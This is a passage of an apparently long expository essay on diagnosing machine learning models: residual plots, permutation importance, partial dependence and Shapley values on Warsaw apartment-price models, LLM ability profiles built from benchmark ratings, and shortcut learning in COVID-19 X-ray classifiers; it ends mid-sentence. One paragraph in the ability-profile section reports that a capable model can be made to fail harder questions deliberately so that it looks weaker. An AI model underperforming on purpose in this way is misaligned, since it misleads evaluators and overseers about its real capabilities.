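where β₀ and β₁ are fixed numbers and ε is noise that averages zero and has the same spread at every x. The usual formulas for confidence intervals rely on these assumptions, so she checks them by plotting the residuals against x. According to *Regression diagnostics*, a statistics column for scientists, the plot should have zero mean, constant spread and no overall trend if the assumptions hold. A bend can mean that the equation needs a nonlinear term, and a changing spread means that the noise is larger at some values of x than at others. The absence of an upward or downward slope is no evidence of a good fit, though. As Inferential Thinking's *visual diagnostics* points out, the residuals of every linear regression lack one, because the fitting procedure has already removed it.

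In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small data sets to show why analysts should look at plots. Each has eleven points and gives the same regression line, y = 3 + 0.5x, with an R² of 0.67. In the first, the points scatter around the line. In the second, they follow a smooth arch. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a shallower line and one sits far above it. In the fourth, ten points share the same x, so the eleventh alone determines the slope.

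All four data sets have the same f, so the differences between their residual plots come entirely from the data. The plots show that a straight line is wrong for the second set, but readers don't need them to know what the fitted model is, because its two coefficients specify it completely. Residuals can also fail to show a problem, as in the fourth set, where the point that determines the slope has a residual of zero.

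### One equation with two unknowns

Let m(x) be the true mean of y for cases with input x. For a fixed model, the average residual at x is

average of (y − f(x)) = m(x) − f(x)

The pattern of residuals depends on both the world and the model. Suppose the true mean m(x) is x² and one model always predicts 0, while in a second case m(x) is 0 and the model predicts −x². The average residual at x is x² in both cases. At x = 3, for example, the first model predicts 0 when the true mean is 9, and the second predicts −9 when the true mean is 0, so the average residual is 9 for each. If the noise is also the same, the two plots of residuals against x will look alike, although the first model is a constant and the second is a curve.

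The spread of the residuals at a given x reveals even less, because it is simply the spread of y there, whatever the model.

Classical residual analysis worked well because the analyst already knew f, so she could learn about m from patterns in the residuals. The reading notes *Residual-Diagnostics Plots* list the usual discoveries, such as a variable that she left out or included in the wrong form. With a large machine learning model, she may understand f no better than m, and then the residuals give her one equation with two unknowns. She can run the model and look at f(x) directly, but then she is studying the model's outputs rather than the residuals.

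### A linear model and a random forest

Przemysław Biecek, a statistician in Warsaw, built an example in which the data stay the same and the models differ. *Apartments Data*, a page in the manual for his DALEX software, describes the data as an imitation of Anscombe's quartet for black-box models. The prices are simulated but resemble real ones in Warsaw. *Datasets and models*, a chapter of Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski's textbook *Explanatory Model Analysis*, fits two models to 1,000 of these apartments. Both predict the price per square metre from the construction year, surface area, floor, number of rooms and district. One is a linear regression, and the other is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

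On another 9,000 apartments, with prices from about €1,600 to €6,600, the linear model has a root mean squared error (RMSE) of €283.1 and the forest €283.0. The difference is too small to be a reason for choosing either model.

In *DALEX*, Biecek (2018) sorted his methods by the question they answer: how good the model is, which variables matter most to it, and how they affect its response. He put residual plots under the first question and called them "explainers for model performance", in a section headed "Model understanding". The plots show that the forest has more small residuals than the linear model, but a tenth of its residuals are larger than the linear model's largest.

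The linear model's residuals have an odd shape of their own. The book-club page *Apartment-prices* describes two separate humps, at about −200 and 400, and suggests that the model may lack a yes-or-no variable. Some arithmetic supports this. The residuals average roughly zero, so about two-thirds of them must be in the lower hump and one-third in the upper. If every residual were exactly at the centre of its hump, the RMSE would be

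√(⅔ × 200² + ⅓ × 400²) ≈ 283

which is what the linear model scored. The positions of the humps are rough readings from a histogram, so the close match is partly luck, but nearly all of the model's error seems to come from one missing fact, worth about €600 per square metre. The histogram does not identify the fact.

The forest's worst errors are also mostly in one direction. *DALEX Stories* (2018), a SmarterPoland.pl blog post in which Biecek retells the case, reports that the forest heavily underprices expensive apartments and advises against using it for predictions. If this finding comes from plotting residuals against observed prices, noise could explain part of it. Even a perfect model, with f = m, would have positive residuals for many of the highest prices, because upward noise raises both the price and the residual. Here the noise is small, as later models of the same data would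 show, so most of the pattern must be due to the forest.

A user pricing one apartment can check the model's residuals on similar apartments. In *Local-diagnostics Plots*, another chapter of the textbook, the forest's residuals centre on zero overall but on about €500 among the 25 apartments most similar to the one being priced. The user would have good reason to raise the forest's estimate, even if she didn't know why it was low.

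### What the forest had learned about old buildings

To find the missing fact, Biecek turned to permutation importance, the rise in loss when somebody shuffles one feature among the cases. An early draft of the textbook's chapter *Variable’s Importance* gives these figures for the linear model:

| Feature shuffled | RMSE | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 281.8 | |
| Construction year | 281.8 | 0.0 |
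| Number of rooms | 293.8 | 12.0 |
| Floor | 486.1 | 204.2 |
| Surface area | 614.4 | 332.6 |
| District | 1,018.9 | 737.0 |

Shuffling the construction year did not change the linear model's error, but it clearly raised the forest's. The linear model's result alone could mean that buyers don't care when a building was built, or that they do care and the model failed to capture the effect on price.

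Partial dependence profiles, which Jerome Friedman introduced, separate these possibilities. To compute one for feature j, an analyst sets that feature to a value z in every case, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the predictions:

PDⱼ(z) = (1/n) × (sum over all n cases of f(x with feature j set to z))

She repeats this for a range of values and plots the results. The formula contains no y, so it passes the label test. For a linear model, the profile adds little. Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024) prove in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values* that, for an ordinary linear regression, the profile's slope equals the coefficient.

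*Partial-dependence Profiles*, also from the textbook, reports that the forest's profile for construction year is U-shaped, with the highest predicted prices for very old and very new buildings and lower ones for those in between. Biecek and Burzykowski had simulated the prices to reflect the poor materials that builders used in the rush after the Second World War. The U is nearly symmetrical. Gierlak (2022), in *Regression example*, used software to divide the profile of a similar forest into steps and got cuts at 1937 and 1992, which leaves 18 years at each end of the data's range of 1920 to 2010. A straight line can't follow a U, and the high prices of old buildings tilt it down while those of new buildings tilt it up, so the linear model ends up with almost no slope.

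The missing yes-or-no variable is therefore whether the building dates from the middle period. The linear model overprices apartments in those buildings by about €200 per square metre and underprices the rest by about €400. These residuals arise because prices depend on the construction year in a U shape, while the model's predictions barely depend on it. Both facts are needed to explain the residuals, as expected from the difference m(x) − f(x).

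A profile for surface area similarly helps explain the forest's errors. Prices per square metre fall as apartments get larger, and the forest's profile falls less steeply than the linear model's. *Partial-dependence Profiles* attributes this to the tendency of random forests to pull predictions towards the average. The forest will therefore price small apartments too low and large ones too high, which probably explains why it underprices some expensive apartments.

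A partial dependence profile is an interpretation in the narrow sense, but it can mislead because it is an average. In a forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, the effect of age differed so much between groups of passengers that the average profile fitted some of them badly. In the apartment forest, by contrast, almost all the individual curves for construction year were U-shaped. Correlated features cause another problem, because the calculation may use combinations of values that no real apartment has. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* gives the example of five rooms in 20 square metres.

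A true description of f can also be a poor guide to the world. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) trains a forest on only 66 samples from an automated laboratory that deposits thin films, then uses partial dependence to summarise how temperature, power and gas flows affect a property of the film. It presents the forest as a readable summary within the range of conditions tried, not as an accurate predictor elsewhere. In the apartment case, choosing between the forest and the linear model for old buildings required residuals or knowledge of how the data arose, because the two models had equal scores.

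### Using the discovery

According to SmarterPoland.pl, a new linear model that drew on the strengths of both originals had a much lower RMSE. The textbook chapters describe what each original model misses and note that fixing it could improve either one, but they don't fit the new model. Gierlak fits it by replacing the construction year with the three periods from the forest's profile and merging the ten districts into three groups. Her model is generally more accurate than the original linear model.

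*SAFE ML* (Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues, 2019) automates the procedure. The software trains a complex model, computes its partial dependence profile for each numerical feature, and finds the points where the profile changes level. It turns the intervals between those points into yes-or-no features and fits a simple model to them. On the simulated Warsaw apartments, the simple model's mean squared error was 65 times smaller than a plain linear regression's, while the complex model's was only 7 times smaller. (The figures in the published table are labelled as scaled errors, but they agree with the text only if larger figures are better.) If the plain regression had its usual RMSE of about €283, the simple model's RMSE was roughly 283/√65 ≈ €35.

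On real property data, the same procedure reduced the mean squared error by much less, a factor of 1.32 for Boston house prices and 1.38 for another real-estate dataset. Gosiewska and colleagues also chose the software's settings by their performance on the test data, which makes all of these figures look better than they should. The Warsaw data contained a large, simple pattern for the method to find, because Biecek had made them to illustrate it.

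An analyst could also have found the U-shaped relation between price and construction year without the forest, by plotting the linear model's residuals against construction year. The residuals would have been high for the oldest and newest buildings and low for those in between. Since the coefficients show that the model's predictions barely change with construction year, she could have inferred that the prices follow the same U. This is classical residual analysis, and it would have worked here with one plot per feature. A forest is more useful when the pattern involves several features at once and nobody knows what to plot.

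### Dividing the loss among the features

Permutation importance depends on both the model and the data. Statisticians faced the same difficulty long before random forests. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, reviews many competing ways to rank the variables in a linear regression and observes that most regression models are not well suited for this purpose.

A newer family of methods divides a model's performance among its features with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed the best-known version, SAGE, in 2020. Let f_S be the model when only the features in a set S are known, with its predictions averaged over the possible values of the others. The value of the set is the loss it saves:

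v(S) = (loss with no features known) − (loss of f_S)

The Shapley value of feature j is the increase in v when j is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. These values add up to the total reduction in loss from the features. The same method can divide the loss on a single case, and SAGE applies it to the average loss.

An invented example shows how these measures differ. Take three independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that

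y = 2x₁ + x₂

f(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃

The model treats the three features exactly alike. It is right about x₁, relies twice as much as it should on x₂, and uses x₃ for no good reason. With squared loss, the results are:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True slope | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Slope of the partial dependence profile | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Permutation importance | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the loss | 4 | 0 | −4 |

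We can check the last row by revealing the features one at a time. With no features known, the model predicts 0, and its mean squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. Revealing x₁ leaves an error of x₂, so the loss falls to 1. Revealing x₂ changes the error to −x₂, so the loss stays at 1. Revealing x₃ adds 2² = 4, which brings the loss back to 5. Because the features are independent and the model adds them up, any other order gives the same contributions.

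Only the partial dependence slopes describe the model alone. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) ranks features by how much their partial dependence profiles vary, and it would rank these three equally. The Shapley values explain the model's performance. Together the features don't improve it, because the harm from x₃ cancels the benefit of x₁. If y were 2x₃ + x₂, x₁ and x₃ would swap values in both of the last two rows without any change to f.

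Still, permutation importance does give some information about f. If a model ignores a feature, shuffling that feature changes no predictions, so its importance is exactly zero. A clearly nonzero importance therefore proves that the model uses the feature. The online textbook chapter *Feature Importance and Variable Selection* similarly explains that a high score shows that the model relied on the variable under the observed distribution of data, but not that changing the variable in the world would change the outcome. A feature that the model uses can still score near zero, as x₃ shows.

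Even this one-way inference can fail with SAGE. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model uses only x₁. In its ideal form, SAGE gives all the credit to whichever feature comes first in the order, because each determines the other. Each therefore gets half the credit on average, even though the model never uses x₂. In practice, programs often fill in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. This gives x₂ no credit, but the model is then run on impossible cases in which x₁ and x₂ differ.

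*Introduction to Feature Importance*, a chapter of another online textbook, covers permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out, a method in which the analyst removes a feature, trains a new model and compares the losses. If two features are identical, removing either one barely changes the loss, because the new model can use the other. Both features therefore score about zero, even if the original model depends entirely on one of them. The score is useful to someone deciding which data to collect, but it measures the difference in loss between two models and doesn't interpret either one.

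### When performance drops

The same sharing rule can also divide a change in performance among changes in the data. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2023), by Haoran Zhang and three co-authors, assumes a causal graph of how the data arise, splits the data's distribution into the graph's mechanisms, and uses Shapley values to assign each mechanism part of the drop in performance. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), by Tiffany Cai, Hongseok Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky, distinguishes a change in how common different inputs are from a change in how outcomes depend on inputs.

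The linear apartment model can serve as an example, with its residuals rounded to −200 for buildings from the middle period and 400 for the rest. Suppose that two things happen after the model goes into use. The share of apartments outside the middle period rises from a third to a half, and all prices rise by €100 per square metre, so that the residuals become −100 and 500. The mean squared errors are:

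| | Old prices | New prices |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix of buildings | 80,000 | 90,000 |
| New mix of buildings | 100,000 | 130,000 |

The loss has risen by 50,000. If the mix changes first, it adds 20,000 and the prices then add 30,000. If the prices change first, they add 10,000 and the mix then adds 40,000. Averaging each contribution over the two orders assigns 30,000 to the mix and 20,000 to the prices.

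The model is the same function in all four cells, so for that function, the changes in the data explain the drop. The model still affects the size of each part. A model that had learned the U shape would have had about the same error on every kind of building, so the new mix would have barely changed its performance.

The division also does not show how much a repair would reduce the loss. Adding €100 to every prediction would undo the effect of the price rise and cut the loss from 130,000 to 100,000. That reduction of 30,000 is larger than the 20,000 the calculation had assigned to prices.

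## Capability profiles of language models built from test scores

The two apartment-price models each did one task, so an analyst could compare their errors across five features. A large language model, a network that replies to text with text, does thousands of tasks, and its inputs have no fixed list of features. Developers usually summarise its performance by its average score on a benchmark, a published set of questions with known answers. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest, but that average doesn't show how its performance differed between the easiest and hardest problems.

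Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose replacing such averages with a profile of 18 abilities, which they calculate from a model's test results. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. They claim that comparing the profile with what a question requires allows "*causal* explanation and prediction". Microsoft's web page about the method, *ADeLe*, similarly refers to the underlying capabilities that "drive" a model's performance. If the claim is right, performance data can explain a model's behaviour.

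### Rating the questions

Zhou and colleagues first wrote 18 rubrics for rating the demands of a test question, each on a scale from level 0 (none) to level 5+ (very high). Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to finish it, both of which make a question harder without requiring more thought or knowledge. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

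A puzzle that asks what follows from four premises, including "all A are B" and "some B are C", might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. For the knowledge rubrics, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a rule of thumb, each step up a level should reduce the number of people who can answer a question by a factor of about ten.

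GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced about 290,000 ratings. To check them, five of the co-authors rated 50 questions for each rubric and settled their disagreements by discussion or majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. The check shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as people who know them well do, but not that the rubrics divide up the difficulty of questions correctly.

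### From success curves to ability scores

The idea of putting ability and difficulty on one scale comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes its subject as latent variables, quantities that nobody observes directly and that testers infer from people's answers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

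P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Other versions add a parameter for how sharply success depends on ability, and another for guessing.

A statistician estimates every ability θ and every difficulty b together, from a table showing who answered which questions correctly. Adding 10 to all the abilities and all the difficulties would leave every prediction unchanged, so the numbers are meaningful only relative to the people and questions in the table. The statistician also can't use the model to predict whether someone will correctly answer a question that nobody in the table has tried.

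Zhou and colleagues avoid both limitations by using the rated demand in place of b. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, they take the questions at each level of that scale, leave out any question with a higher demand on another scale, and plot the model's success rate against the level. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the points. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, though they calculate it as the area under the curve, which is usually about the same number. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 on the natural science scale, based on the 3,785 questions that remained, so it should succeed on about half of questions at that level and on more of the easier ones.

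The model answered 62% of those questions correctly. If someone added 500 copies of each level-5 question, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because the fit weights the levels equally regardless of how many questions each contains. Zhou and colleagues therefore regard ability as a property of the model alone, and performance as a property of the model and the question set together. But marking the same responses against a different answer key would change the ability score, so by the label test it is still a measure of performance.

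The curve also depends on Zhou and colleagues' assumption that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, a point they give half of the total weight in the fit. The assumption matters little for weak models, which fail nearly everything at level 5. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models tested, answered 84% of the questions correctly, so some of its scores depend heavily on the curve's shape beyond the last real data. Models have improved a great deal since then, and newer models' scores would depend on it even more. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding further levels to the rubrics, with harder questions to match.

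### Predicting success on new questions

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to predict from a question's 19 ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They compared this forest with a second one, which received an average of numerical codes for the question's words, and with a smaller language model trained on the questions' full text.

The table gives each predictor's AUC for separating the questions a model got right from those it got wrong, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. "Familiar" means the predictor had trained on other questions from the same tasks.

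| What the predictor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Word codes | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Full text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

On familiar tasks, the forest with all the ratings did as well as the language model, although it trained in seconds and the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. On new benchmarks, the forest was clearly better. Its predicted probabilities were also more accurate, differing from the actual success rates by an average of 0.037 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.121 for the language model. Using a model's average accuracy as the prediction for every question would give an AUC of 0.5.

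These results are good, but the forest did not use the ability scores. Its inputs describe the questions, and it learned each model's weaknesses directly from that model's earlier successes and failures. The results are evidence that the ratings capture much of what makes questions hard for language models, but not that a model has 18 abilities. A forest given only guessability and five of the demand scales scored 0.742 on new benchmarks, almost the same as with all 19 ratings. Three features unrelated to reasoning or knowledge were enough to achieve much of the success on familiar tasks.

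### A failure explained by a missing ability

To show how a profile explains a failure, Zhou and colleagues imagine a model with four abilities that is given a question with four demands. The last row gives the result of the Rasch formula for each ability and its matching demand.

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
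| Chance of success on this scale alone | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

They predict that the model will fail and attribute the failure to its insufficient ability on the second scale. One real question from a medical benchmark, about a 58-year-old man, was rated 5 for applied science (which includes medicine), 4 for natural science and 3 for logical reasoning. If a model with abilities of 3, 5 and 5 on those scales got it wrong, the profile would point to a lack of medical knowledge, not poor logic. A developer might then try giving the model medical reference material.

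This explanation assumes that strength on one scale can't make up for weakness on another. If it can't, the model's overall chance of success should be no higher than its lowest chance, 12%. But Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting answers directly from the ability scores, by combining the chances p₁, p₂ and so on into a generalised mean:

S = (average of all the pᵢʳ)^(1/r)

A very negative r makes S approach the lowest chance, and r = 1 gives the ordinary average. Of the three values they report, r = 0.25 worked best, with an AUC of 0.757, against 0.738 for the geometric mean (r = 0). Without their term for guessing, the imagined question has a 57% chance of success under r = 0.25 and 52% under the geometric mean. These percentages may be quite inaccurate, because the AUC depends only on how the formula ranks questions. Still, the formula that predicted best lets strengths compensate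 for weaknesses, unlike the explanation of the failure.

Even the 0.757 is weak evidence for the profiles. A model's abilities are the same 18 numbers for every question, so only the ratings differ between questions. A formula that assigned every model the same abilities would still rank demanding questions as harder. One could test what a profile contributes by substituting another model's profile and measuring how much worse the predictions get.

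### Is the explanation circular?

Suppose someone explains a model's failure on a hard logic puzzle by saying that its logical ability is only 2, and her evidence for that score is that the model usually fails hard logic puzzles. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in a 1673 play, in which a would-be doctor says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Páez objected on much the same grounds to explaining a network's success by its reliability.

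One reply is that the score comes from other questions, so it doesn't include the failure it is supposed to explain and could have led to a false prediction. The success curve also predicts how much more often the model will succeed if the puzzle is one level easier, whereas Molière's doctor could not work out the effect of half a dose from opium's sleep-inducing power. The scores also condense more than 16,000 marked answers into eighteen numbers, which should apply to both a law exam and a chemistry quiz. Those who think science explains by unifying results will count this in the scores' favour.

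I think the reply shows that the score isn't circular, but the score still doesn't explain much. The success curve is what Cummins calls an effect, a regularity that still needs explaining. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses a technique from human testing to extract shared dimensions from models' benchmark scores, and it calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive. That more modest description would also suit the ability profiles.

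One defence of the stronger claim draws on *Extended Intelligence* (2022), which treats intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and holds that a system's causal powers are the basis of its dispositions. Fragility is a more familiar disposition. If we learn that a glass broke because it was fragile, we learn that the cause lay partly in the glass and not only in an unusually hard knock, but we don't learn what made the glass fragile. Similarly, a low ability score gives us reason to think that a failure was typical of the model and not due to bad luck or an ambiguous question. This is useful to someone deciding whether to try the question again, but she still won't know how the model arrived at its answer.

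The demand ratings may come closer to explaining performance than the ability scores do. When a model scores lower on one benchmark than on another, the ratings may show that the first requires more specialised knowledge. The ratings come from the questions, so this explanation is not circular. They also showed that some benchmarks measure something other than what their makers intended. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most other scales, so a low score need not mean poor logic.

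### What would count against an ability score

A single surprising answer would not show that a score is wrong, because a model with an ability of 4.3 will sometimes fail a question at level 2. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance and calls one failed question "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

Two patterns of results could count against the score. First, if the model's success rate didn't fall as the demand rose, no level could sensibly be called its ability. One would have to check this in the raw success rates, because the assumption about level 20 makes the fitted curve fall anyway. Second, the model might do much better on one set of level-4 questions than on another set with the same ratings. An ability that belongs to the model alone shouldn't depend on which level-4 questions the test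 includes.

The results on new benchmarks partly test this. For GPT-4o, the forest's AUC fell only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks, but for o1 it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Something that the ratings miss, or that varies between benchmarks, must make questions hard for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to combinations of demands missing from the training data and to a shortage of very hard questions. Both explanations are plausible, but researchers should decide beforehand how large a decline would count as evidence against the scales, because otherwise they could attribute any failed prediction to missing data.

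Experiments would test such explanations more decisively. If a model failed because a question demanded too much medical knowledge, supplying that knowledge while keeping the required reasoning the same should help. If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong. Experiments would also separate the effects of scales that rise and fall together. The scale for abstraction and concept learning correlates above 0.8 with two others, so a model that fails a question with high ratings on all three could lack any of the three abilities.

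*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses experiments of this kind to diagnose models that handle images as well as text. It breaks a task into prerequisites and measures success on the final step under three conditions: with no help, with the prerequisites correctly supplied, and with false ones supplied. Suppose a model has to add up the values in a bar chart and succeeds 40% of the time (the figures are invented). If it succeeds 90% of the time when given the correct values, its main problem is reading the chart rather than adding. Woodward would accept this as an explanation of the low score because it shows how the score changes when researchers change one factor. The explanation still relies on performance data, but the researchers collected those data by intervening.

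### Are the abilities stable?

Researchers who extract abilities from the scores of many models disagree on how many abilities there are. As Zhou and colleagues recount, Burnell and co-authors found three factors in 2023, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor in 2024. The results differ most likely because the researchers studied different models. Such an analysis remains useful for human populations because they change slowly, but new language models appear every few months.

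Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that these factors often stand in for the size of the models. Larger models do better on almost everything, so the main pattern in any table of scores reflects differences in size. If "general ability" really measures size, then explaining a high score by general ability adds nothing to saying that the model is large. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences a model's capabilities, and the capabilities influence its scores with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, the statistical model removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an approach based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

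This problem doesn't arise in the same form for Zhou and colleagues, who calculate each profile from a single model's answers. Adding a model to the study therefore doesn't change the other models' scores. The profiles also stayed nearly the same when the team removed most of the redundant questions, leaving 6,179. This is good evidence that the profiles are stable across questions from these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that they would be the same on other benchmarks.

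An ability of 4 in logic might not be comparable with an ability of 4 in social science if the rubrics disagreed with people's success rates. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) takes the rate at which people answered each question correctly, estimates what the rate would be for the whole world's population, and converts that estimate into a level of difficulty.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) takes the term "nomological network" from psychology, where it means a set of lawful connections that link an unobserved quantity to other such quantities and to things people can observe. The more connections a theory of "logical ability" includes, the more ways there are to find it wrong, and the more the term means beyond a set of test results.

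### Abilities and the inside of the model

A stable ability score does not have to correspond to any part of the network. Zhou and colleagues adapted their scales largely from research on people, animals and earlier AI systems, and chose them partly because people find them meaningful. A network could use quite different computations for syllogisms, card puzzles and exam questions and still produce a smooth success curve for logical reasoning, as long as each computation became less reliable as the tasks demanded more reasoning.

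Sometimes scores are low for reasons unrelated to the named ability. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI model not trained to follow instructions, answered 16% of the questions correctly and received very low ability scores. Zhou and colleagues observe that it frequently repeated the question instead of answering it. When it did this with a logic puzzle, low logical ability would have been the wrong explanation for the failure, even though the low score correctly predicted it.

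*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes capabilities that are latent in a model, which people can bring out by prompting it differently or steering its internal activity, from capabilities that are absent and require more training. A low ability score could reflect either. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore seems right to extend this kind of measurement to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do.

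Zhou and colleagues themselves describe the most awkward problem with treating the scores as explanations. A dishonest company could use the published rubrics to make a capable model fail questions above a chosen level, giving it the believable profile of a weaker model. The two models could then have identical success curves on all 18 scales, although only one has the ability to answer the hard questions. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to find a prompt that brings out the hidden answers or examine the network's internals.

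## Feature attribution: chest X-ray classifiers that relied on shortcuts

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. They should therefore show what a model responds to, which test scores don't show. Researchers used them in 2020, after several teams had reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that these networks relied on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the data at hand but have no lasting link to the disease. The teams that built them had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering on the X-rays, would predict the diagnosis perfectly.

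### A large fall at other hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues trained the same kind of network on two datasets. The first imitated the published work by combining 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one US hospital with 408 X-rays, about three-quarters of them positive, from scientific papers and websites. The second came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several. They tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other.

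| Training data | AUC, same sources | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital and publications | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues describe this as a loss of half the performance. The first network's margin over the 0.5 expected from random guessing fell from 0.492 to 0.26, and the second's fell from 0.495 to 0.20.

The drop in performance shows that much of what the networks had learned did not carry over, but it doesn't show what they had learned. They might have learned real signs of disease. X-rays that doctors choose for publication probably show clear signs of disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected people have normal-looking lungs. To check this, the team counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The gap persisted, as it did when they trained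 simpler models. Shortcuts were then the best explanation, but the team had reached it only by ruling out others.

The source of the networks' remaining performance is also unclear, because some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray did so almost as well on the other dataset, and in both datasets women made up a smaller share of the positive sources than of the negative ones (36% against 44% in one, 43% against 51% in the other). A network that used sex could therefore perform slightly better on both datasets, though sex alone would give an AUC of only about 0.54.

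The direction of the X-ray beam could have had the opposite effect. In Valencia, 58% of the positive images but 5% of the negative ones were front-to-back views. In the other dataset, such views were more common in the negative source (40%) than in the positive one (26%). A network trained on the Valencia images that treated this view as a sign of COVID-19 would have lost accuracy on the other dataset, even if it also recognised diseased lungs. A network's score at a new hospital can therefore overstate or understate how well it recognises disease.

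### Three ways to score the parts of an input

Many attribution methods give an explanation of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Each z is 1 if a part of the input is present and 0 if it is hidden, and φ is that part's score. g is a simple approximation of the model f near one input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, showed that six existing methods share this form.

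Suppose an invented classifier looks for a text marker, m, and a shadow on the lung, s, and computes

f = m + s − ms

The output is 1 if either is present and 0 if neither is. We want to explain the output for an image that contains both.

The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as one part changes slightly. The gradient for the marker is 1 − s, which is zero because the shadow is present (s = 1). The gradient for the shadow is also zero. Fading either one slightly would not change the output, because the other is enough.

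Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the method that found the snow behind the husky classifier's mistake. It fits a straight-line formula to the model's outputs on altered versions of the input. If a version's weight in the fit halves with each hidden part, the result is as follows:

| Marker | Shadow | Model's output | Weight | LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
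| Present | Present | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Present | Hidden | 1 | ½ | 0.78 |
| Hidden | Present | 1 | ½ | 0.78 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0 | ¼ | 0.44 |

The formula is 4/9 + m/3 + s/3, so each part scores ⅓.

We find the Shapley values by adding the parts one at a time. The first part added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each part averages ½ over the two orders. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) explains that Lundberg and Lee argued for Shapley values because these are the only scores of this form with three desirable properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The exact calculation is impractical for large inputs, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the usual general-purpose approximation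 assumes that features are independent and the model is linear.

The scores of 0, ⅓ and ½ are all correct answers to different questions. None of them shows that either part is enough by itself, which is the most useful fact about this classifier.

All three methods need only f and some inputs, so they pass the label test, unlike the Shapley values used to divide the apartment-price model's loss. They can also reveal problems in a model that scores well. In an example from *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), a random forest classified online posts about Christianity and atheism with 92.4% accuracy, but LIME showed that the model relied on quirks of the dataset.

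### What the X-ray maps highlighted

For an image, the scores are usually drawn as a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients:

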